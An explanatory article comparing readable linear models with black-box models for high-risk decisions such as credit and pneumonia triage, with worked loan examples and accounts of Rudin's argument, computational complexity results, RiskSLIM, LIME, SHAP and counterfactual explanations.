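# Linear models and black-box models under explainability rules for high-risk AI

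## Linear models, black-box models and high-risk decisions

A predictive model is a rule, derived from past cases, that uses recorded facts about a new case to estimate something still unknown. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and welfare offices, hospitals and employers use them to estimate eligibility, illness and job performance. Laws increasingly require these organisations to explain their decisions to somebody, at least partly. How hard that is depends a good deal on the kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, so anyone who has the numbers can redo the calculation by hand. Other models contain thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers with no comparable summary, so an organisation that uses one needs another method to explain its output.

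### From features to a score

A model's inputs are its features, such as a loan applicant's income or number of missed payments. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general scheme. Each past case in a dataset pairs feature values x with a known outcome y, and an unknown real-world process f* connects the two. A learning algorithm takes these pairs and returns a function f that approximates f*. That function is the model, and it stays the same from one applicant to the next until someone retrains it.

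Linear regression restricts f to a weighted sum. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, write it as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where a₀ is a baseline and the k's are the coefficients. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction in which its feature moves the prediction, and its size gives how far the prediction moves per unit of that feature. Training usually consists of finding the coefficients that make the squared gaps between predictions and recorded outcomes as small as possible.

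This works for quantities such as rent or blood pressure. It works less well for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, because the sum can fall below 0 or above 1, and then it cannot be a probability. Logistic regression avoids this by doing the addition on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, so every sum s corresponds to a valid probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example: when the probability of default doubles from 10% to 20%, the odds go from one default for every nine repayments to one for every four. That multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. Training a logistic regression means finding the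 coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

Suppose a lender has fitted the following model, with the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) in percent:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.10 × years with the bank

The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 40%. An applicant has missed 2 payments, has a ratio of 40 and has been with the bank for 5 years.

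| Term | Applicant's value | Coefficient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 40 | +0.03 | +1.2 |
| Years with the bank | 5 | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | +0.3 |

Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of about 57%, which is above the 40% limit, so the lender refuses the loan. The limit corresponds to log-odds of about −0.41, so the applicant is roughly 0.7 over it. With one missed payment instead of two, the sum would be −0.5 and the probability 38%, and the lender would approve the loan. The table also shows that comparing raw coefficients without looking at their units is misleading. The debt ratio's coefficient of 0.03 looks negligible beside the 0.8 for missed payments, yet the debt ratio contributes three quarters as much to the sum.

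A coefficient acts on the log-odds, so its effect on the probability varies. For this applicant, the second missed payment raises the probability of default from 38% to 57%. For a customer of thirteen years with a ratio of 10 and a clean record, a first missed payment raises it from about 5% to 10%. In both cases the odds grow by the same factor, about 2.2.

Credit officers often use such a model in the form of a scorecard, a table of points. Multiplying the loan formula by ten and dropping the baseline gives 8 points per missed payment, 3 points per ten percentage points of debt ratio, and 1 point off per year with the bank. The lender refuses applicants with 16 points or more, and this applicant has 23. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) lists credit, criminal recidivism and healthcare among the fields that use such tables, and warns that sorting coefficients into bands to get the points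 loses some information and some accuracy. Real credit scorecards are a little more elaborate. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the lender sorting each feature into bands, giving each band a value that reflects how common it is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters, and multiplying that value by the fitted coefficient.

According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), statistical credit scoring goes back to David Durand's 1941 work on instalment loans. Logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s and remains the default in regulated retail lending.

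### Complexity and secrecy

A linear model gives every unit of a feature the same weight, regardless of the other features. In the loan formula, a missed payment adds 0.8 whether the customer is new or has been with the lender for twenty years. Sudjianto and Burakov make the same observation about scorecards, where using 85% of the available credit gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones. A lender may well suspect that the same credit use signals a different risk in each case.

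Gradient-boosted trees allow for such differences. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. For example, it might test whether an applicant has missed more than one payment and, if so, whether they have been with the bank for less than three years. A single small tree is easy to follow. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. For a loan, the total is again a log-odds, so the last step is a sum, as in a scorecard. But each term is now a whole tree, and missed payments may appear in hundreds of trees, alongside different features each time. The 2026 paper on hybrid credit scoring remarks that with such an ensemble the lender has no coefficient table to give a regulator, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) likewise finds it hard to gauge what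 any single feature contributes.

Neural networks become similarly hard to explain in a different way. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much like a small regression, then applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The nonlinear function keeps the layers from collapsing into one linear model, but it also makes the effect of each feature depend on all the others. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that with thousands of parameters interacting in this way, nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. It gives the language model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a more extreme case. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, but even printing out all the numbers would explain very little about how the inputs led to the output.

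Lenders accept this because complex models can be better at ranking applicants by risk. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a defaulter) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model gives two eventual defaulters probabilities of 57% and 30%, and gives three people who repay 38%, 12% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Halving them all would leave it unchanged, but a lender with a fixed 40% limit would then approve many more people.

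A model can also be opaque because it is secret, regardless of its structure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. Outsiders cannot read the formula because it is a trade secret.

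An analyst at least knows which features a complicated but open model uses and what form it has, and can probe it piece by piece, but may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret model. Rudin adds that secrecy can lead to complexity, because competitors could easily reconstruct a very simple formula from its outputs, which gives a vendor a reason to make the product more complicated than the task requires. The loan formula above would also be a black box in the secret sense if the lender kept its four numbers private, and a refused applicant could not tell it from a neural network. Choosing a linear model removes only the complexity, and whether to disclose the model is a separate decision.

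Secrecy can also leave the organisation that makes the decision without a full understanding of the model it uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

### What needs explaining, and to whom

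A request to "explain the model" may concern the whole model, a single decision, or the process around both. An explanation of the whole model, which researchers call a global explanation, describes how features drive outputs across all applicants. For the lender above, the formula and the 40% limit do this completely. An explanation of one decision, which they call a local explanation, accounts for this applicant's 57%. An explanation of the process covers matters that no formula contains, such as who built the system, which data they used, how they tested it and who can review a refusal. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in design and use, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasons for a particular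 result.

Even with a linear model, explaining one decision requires a point of comparison. The table above measures each contribution from zero, and missed payments contribute most. If the applicant is instead compared with someone the lender approved despite 2 missed payments, with a ratio of 15 and the same 5 years at the bank, the whole difference comes from debt. Sudjianto and Burakov found this effect in a simulation with a boosted-tree model. They compared one refused applicant with two groups, using the same model and applicant record each time. The applicant's biggest disadvantage was a recent serious delinquency when compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but heavy use of credit when compared with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories.

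The explanation needed also depends on the audience. A regulator or auditor has to judge how a system behaves over a whole population, including whether it disadvantages some groups, and so mainly needs the global account and the record of the process. Professional users, such as loan officers or doctors, have to decide how far to rely on an output. If a loan officer learns that both missed payments fell during a hospital stay, it helps to know that together they added 1.6 to the log-odds, because that is the part of the log-odds now in doubt. The person affected mostly wants the local account. According to the ICO guidance, they can use it to challenge a decision that rests on faulty reasoning, or to change their behaviour and get a better result next time. Our applicant might dispute that the second payment was late, or might pay off some debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly match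 global explanation to developers, validators and regulators and local explanation to customers, and they complain that most existing requirements on financial firms do not distinguish between audiences.

The European Union's AI Act lists the decisions that count as high risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, they include scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, hiring and managing workers, admitting and assessing students, pricing life and health insurance and triaging emergency patients, along with certain uses in policing, migration and the courts. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high risk. Most of the duties for high-risk AI were postponed in 2026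 and will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. What an organisation must explain depends on the audience, ranging from technical documentation for authorities to reasons for the person affected. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons.

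The vocabulary is unsettled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how far people can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far they can account for its output. They note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words almost the other way round. Plainer terms are "readable model", for a model whose own structure serves as its explanation, and "post-hoc explanation", for an explanation that a separate method produces after training.

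People who agree that high-risk decisions need some kind of accounting disagree about how to provide it. Rudin would use a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial firms use a complex model where it performs better, with safeguards, and explain its outputs afterwards with methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Others would put less weight on explanations and rely on testing whether the system is accurate and fair.

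## The case for models whose coefficients can be read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would replace explained black boxes with readable models, which include short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees as well as linear models. She gives no general definition of a readable model, because what people can follow differs from field to field. For tables of meaningful features, such as credit files, she often looks for sparse models, which have few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, a linear model with three coefficients is readable and one with three hundred probably isn't.

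### Why an explanation may not be enough

A common kind of post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the black box. Rudin argues that if the simpler model matched in every case, the organisation could use it and discard the black box. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

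An organisation that runs both models and compares their outputs can catch some of these failures, but not the cases in which both models give the same output for different reasons. Rudin considers those cases the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a secret tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. A linear model fitted to nonlinear scores leaves errors, and any feature that correlates with those errors can get a nonzero coefficient. ProPublica's coefficients were readable, but they described ProPublica's model rather than COMPAS. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

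The argument has less force against explanations that don't imitate the whole model. For example, a lender might give an applicant the counterfactual explanation that $1,000 less debt would have got them the loan, and can check this exactly by running the black box on the altered file. Rudin instead objects that many changes would reverse a refusal, and that the smallest one for a given person depends partly on circumstances that aren't in the database.

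A readable formula also helps professionals account for information that a score leaves out. The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a published formula, they could see the omission and judge how far to adjust the result. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have more than 130 entries, will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms for a model with three features.

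Rudin proposes two rules for governments to consider. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Both depend on her claim that readable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes on this kind of data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) accepts black boxes for high-stakes decisions only where they are "absolutely necessary", and adds that it is unclear whether any such case exists.

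### What an applicant can work out

A lender with a readable model, such as the loan formula, can instead give the applicant the table of contributions. The table is the whole calculation, so its fidelity to the model is perfect. If the bank recorded the second missed payment by mistake, the applicant can correct that entry and show that the refusal was wrong.

The coefficients also give exact counterfactuals. On the log-odds scale, the refused applicant was about 0.705 over the lender's limit. Dividing 0.705 by the size of a coefficient gives how much that feature alone would have had to change to bring the applicant down to the limit.

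| Feature | Applicant's value | Change needed | Value at which the lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.705 / 0.8 = 0.88, so one fewer | 1 (probability about 38%) |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 40 | 0.705 / 0.03 = 23.5 lower | about 16.5 |
| Years with the bank | 5 | 0.705 / 0.10 = 7.05 more | just over 12 |

The applicant could also combine changes. A ratio of 25 and three more years with the bank would bring the log-odds to −0.45 and the probability to 39%. This partly answers Rudin's worry about counterfactuals, because the applicant can see all the possible changes and choose among them, so the lender doesn't have to guess which is easiest. With a black box, someone has to search for such changes by testing altered files.

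These statements are exact only about the lender's decision. Lowering the debt ratio to 16.5 would get the loan approved, but it might not make the applicant more likely to repay, because a coefficient can describe the model perfectly and still be misleading about the world.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Research in computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, gives the view some formal support. A question counts as easy if the steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the size. For the hard questions below, no known method stays that fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared linear models, decision trees and neural networks on this basis, using yes-or-no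 features and a yes-or-no output.

A small points system shows why it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a linear model's decision. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a recent missed payment, 2 for a high debt ratio, 1 for being a new customer and 1 for having no savings, and refuses anyone with 4 points or more. An applicant to whom all four apply has 7 points. The fewest changes can be found by removing the largest contributions first. Without the missed payment the total is 4, which is still a refusal, and without the high debt ratio as well it is 2, so the minimum is two changes.

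The same ordering gives the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. The missed payment alone gives 3 points, which isn't enough, but the missed payment and the high debt together give 5, which guarantees the refusal. Sorting works because each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the others. In a neural network, a feature's effect can depend on the other features, so the search may have to go through a huge number of combinations. Barceló and colleagues proved that both questions are easy for linear models and hard for neural networks. For a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard.

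Counting how many of the possible applicants who share certain facts would be approved is hard for both linear models and neural networks, though easy for decision trees. But Barceló and colleagues found that linear models still have an advantage over neural networks. A computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear model, and can quickly find the exact count if the coefficients are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard. Neither method works for neural networks in general.

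*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines questions about the whole model. One is whether a given set of features determines the output for every possible applicant, so that the remaining features never matter. This is hard to check even for a linear model. In the points system, having no savings can change a decision only if the other three features add up to exactly 3, which they can. Checking that takes eight combinations. With 40 features, the other 39 have about 550 billion combinations, and no known method works quickly for every set of coefficients. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can quickly find the possible totals without listing every combination. In general, though, a bank can publish its entire formula and still be unable to determine quickly whether a certain feature ever changes a decision.

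| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that reverse this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees this decision? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| Does this set of facts guarantee this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many applicants with these facts get a yes? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
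| Does this set of features settle every decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

Barceló and colleagues caution that their results concern the worst case, so a particular neural network may be easier to analyse, and that the ranking of models changes with the question. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human understanding. A linear model with ten thousand features still counts as easy in the first three rows, although no person could read it. The proofs support the claim that linear models allow exact answers about single decisions, but Rudin's demand for few terms needs a separate justification.

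### The pneumonia study

The best-known case of people finding a dangerous error by reading a model comes from an American project of the 1990s. The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and spares patients the risks of a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The team built models with eight methods on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

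The team tested each model by counting the deaths among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. For almost every model, the safest 10%, about 435 people, included at most two deaths. As the team widened the groups to 60% of patients, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The models differed far more in size, with one using ten fitted numbers and the neural network about 600.

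*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened next. Caruana had worked on the original study. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Their AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on the 14,199 patients, and the gap was much wider on a second pneumonia dataset, 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

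The reason was a rule produced by another of the eight methods, a program that writes if-then rules. On one of the datasets, it produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

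Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatic patients. The team could not have collected better data by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would have gone without treatment they needed.

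Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, as a negative coefficient for asthma. Anyone who read the coefficients could see it and change it to zero or a positive number. The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the pattern too, and knew several ways to repair them, such as retraining without the asthma feature. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the networks because they might contain similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might rate them as safe to send home.

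Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data from the 14,199 patients using generalised additive models (GAMs), which fit a curve instead of a straight line to each feature and add the results. Their fullest model also included ten interactions between pairs of features.

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
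| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten interactions | 0.858 |

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. The team had centred every graph so that its average contribution was zero, so deleting one didn't push the predictions up or down overall. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, and the team suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more intensive care. Another graph had an odd shape because the database recorded heart rate as zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or missing.

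In the original account, the readable models made the mistake, and the researchers only inferred that the neural networks shared it. Retellings sometimes attribute the mistake to a black box, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does. A readable model is no less likely to contain such an error, but people have a better chance of finding it. They still need enough medical knowledge to recognise that the coefficient's sign is wrong and to choose a better value, because records of hospital patients cannot show how asthmatic patients fare at home. Caruana and colleagues report that the team could easily have corrected the coefficient, but do not describe doctors doing so.

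In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a hospital could not safely use a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, even with an AUC of 0.95, unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. But staying with the less accurate model also has drawbacks. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which Caruana co-authored, tested eleven models on a separate group of pneumonia patients and found that a neural network did best. It argued that for an illness this common, even small gains in accuracy would probably bring large improvements in care and cost.

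### Scores that fit on a card

A model that doctors or judges use by hand has to be shorter still. Rudin traces these models, called scoring systems, to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points system for predicting parole violations. She notes that physicians have since developed hundreds. Experts usually chose the features and points. Her research group wants an algorithm to choose them from data while keeping the model just as short.

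Rounding the coefficients of a fitted logistic regression is the obvious method, and it often makes the model worse. In the loan formula, rounding 0.8, 0.03 and −0.10 to whole numbers gives 1, 0 and 0, which removes debt and years with the bank from the formula. Scaling the coefficients up before rounding avoids this but produces larger, more awkward numbers.

RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, looks for the best whole numbers directly. It chooses points b₁ to bₚ, each a whole number from −10 to 10, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

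(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of points that are not zero)

Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the usual measure of error in logistic regression. The second is a penalty of λ for every feature in the score, so a feature gets points only if it reduces the average error by more than λ. Ten features already allow about 17 trillion combinations of points, too many to try one by one, so RiskSLIM uses a series of simpler approximations to rule out large groups of combinations at once. According to Rudin, it finds the best score, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of features. FasterRisk, a 2022 method from the same research group, saves time by first finding good short models with decimal coefficients, then trying different scalings before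 rounding them.

One of the scores that RiskSLIM produced estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| 2 or more prior arrests | +1 |
| 5 or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
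|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points and an estimated 73.1% risk of a new arrest. The risk comes from the logistic formula, with log-odds equal to the total points minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The person assessed can check the score in a few seconds and can see what it leaves out, such as employment or the seriousness of the offence.

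RiskSLIM helped produce a World Health Organization questionnaire that screens adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Ustun and colleagues published the questionnaire in 2017. Rudin recalls that a collaborator on that project had spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding and removing features and rounding the results.

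## The case for explaining a black-box model after training

Rudin's proposals have little downside where a readable model is about as accurate as a black box. Where the readable model is less accurate, lenders refuse more people who would have repaid, and hospitals miss more illnesses. The argument for keeping a black box and explaining it after training is that this avoids those extra errors, but it holds only if the explanations are good enough.

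### What accuracy is worth

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) estimated the difference for credit cards. The researchers used about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who had opened a card in 2012 to predict who would default within two years. They compared boosted trees with 518 features to a linear model with five. Under both models, the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

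| Share approved, in a healthy economy | Boosted trees, 518 features | Linear model, 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| People who default | 53.4% | 63.2% |

Of every 1,000 people who would repay, the boosted trees wrongly refuse about 15 fewer than the five-feature linear model does. Of every 1,000 who would default, they approve about 98 fewer. The comparison favours the boosted trees, because a linear model with more features would probably have done better. In the pneumonia project, neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression on one of the datasets. With a gap that large, a hospital using logistic regression can send home more patients who are seriously ill.

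A duty to give reasons does not by itself determine which kind of model to use. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that an explanation can help the person affected understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic, and that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require this either. On this view, a lender that must give an applicant reasons can work them out for boosted trees as well as for a scorecard.

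### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Even a complicated model may be roughly linear close to a single case, and LIME uses this to explain individual decisions. To explain a refusal, it makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and presents the coefficients of that model as the explanation.

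In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes the following sum over the copies z as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the applicant's file, D measures the distance between two files, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The analyst also limits how many features g may use. Ribeiro and colleagues share Rudin's concern about length and point out that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds of features contribute to a prediction.

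One of their examples resembles the asthma case, but they found the error in a black-box model. They trained the model to distinguish newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the error. A post-hoc explanation can therefore expose an error that ordinary testing misses, if someone examines the right case.

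LIME's explanation depends on which copies count as close to the case. Suppose a black box gives a 20% probability of default for any debt-to-income ratio up to 45 and 60% above that, and an applicant has a ratio of 40. If LIME uses only copies with ratios between 36 and 44, the fitted line is flat and the ratio seems not to matter. If it uses equally weighted copies spread evenly from 20 to 60, the line rises by about 1.4 percentage points for each point of the ratio. Neither line shows the jump at 45. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing users the result.

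LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it draws the copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this makes the explanation uncertain and so casts doubt on what it seems to reveal about the model. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the known faults of such methods, including instability and sensitivity to settings, to the way they generate the copies. Its alternative is to train one neural network on all the cases, which then supplies a separate linear formula for each case without drawing new copies.

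### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the gap between one prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. Each feature's share of that gap is its SHAP value.

The calculation needs a background dataset, such as the lender's past applicants. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others vary as they do in the background data. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the applicant's own prediction. Adding the features one at a time leads from the average to the applicant, and each feature gets credit for the change in v when it enters. That change can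 depend on which features are already in, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the number of features in the model. The factorial factor is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature, and 1/3 for the set with both.

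Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this formula has three properties:

- The values add up exactly to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- A feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's value does not fall.

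*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the formula is unique only after someone has chosen v, and that different choices lead to different values.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes very simple. Fixing feature i at the applicant's value always changes v by the coefficient times the distance from the average, regardless of which features are already in S. The average over all orders is therefore the same number:

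φᵢ = kᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose the lender's past applicants had on average 0.5 missed payments, a debt ratio of 25 and 8 years with the bank. The refused applicant then gets these SHAP values on the log-odds scale:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Coefficient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 40 | 25 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
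| Years with the bank | 5 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.3 |
| Sum | | | | +1.95 |

The average log-odds are −2.0 + 0.4 + 0.75 − 0.8 = −1.65, and adding 1.95 gives the applicant's 0.3. The five years with the bank now count against the applicant, although they lowered the sum by 0.5 in the earlier table. Both figures are correct because five years lower the risk compared with none but raise it compared with the average of eight. For a linear model like this one, SHAP adds only this comparison with the average, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

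Other models take far more work. Three features have only eight possible sets, but 30 features have more than a billion, and for each set v is an average over the background data. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression produce SHAP values. These weights are largest for copies that keep almost all or almost none of the applicant's features. The program can then estimate the values from a sample of sets. Faster methods for trees and neural networks use the model's structure.

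### How SHAP hides an interaction

Adding up one number per feature works well when the model itself is additive. A simple model that isn't additive is f = x₁ × x₂. Its output is 1 when both features are 1, and 0 at a baseline where both are 0. If x₁ changes to 1 first, the output stays at 0, and then x₂ raises it to 1 and gets all the credit. In the reverse order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

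The model f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives the same SHAP values for this case as the product x₁x₂. Suppose x₁ means high debt, x₂ means a recent missed payment, and the output is the amount added to the log-odds. An applicant who pays off the debt removes half of the penalty under the sum, but all of it under the product. The SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5 either way. They add up to the correct output, but the applicant cannot tell from them whether the two factors interact.

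### Counterfactuals without the formula

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide up credit at all. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. For a linear model, a little algebra gives such a figure. For a black box, a computer can search for an altered file x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

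Here y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the original file and the altered one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from several random points can produce different answers, which the lender can offer together.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread in the data, then add up the results. A given change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely, and the search tends to alter only a few features.

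They tested this on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. One Black student had an earlier average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a below-average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search raised the earlier average to 5.3, above the top of the usual American scale. With the adjusted distance, it left that average unchanged and raised the exam score to 33.5. In both cases it also changed the student's race to white.

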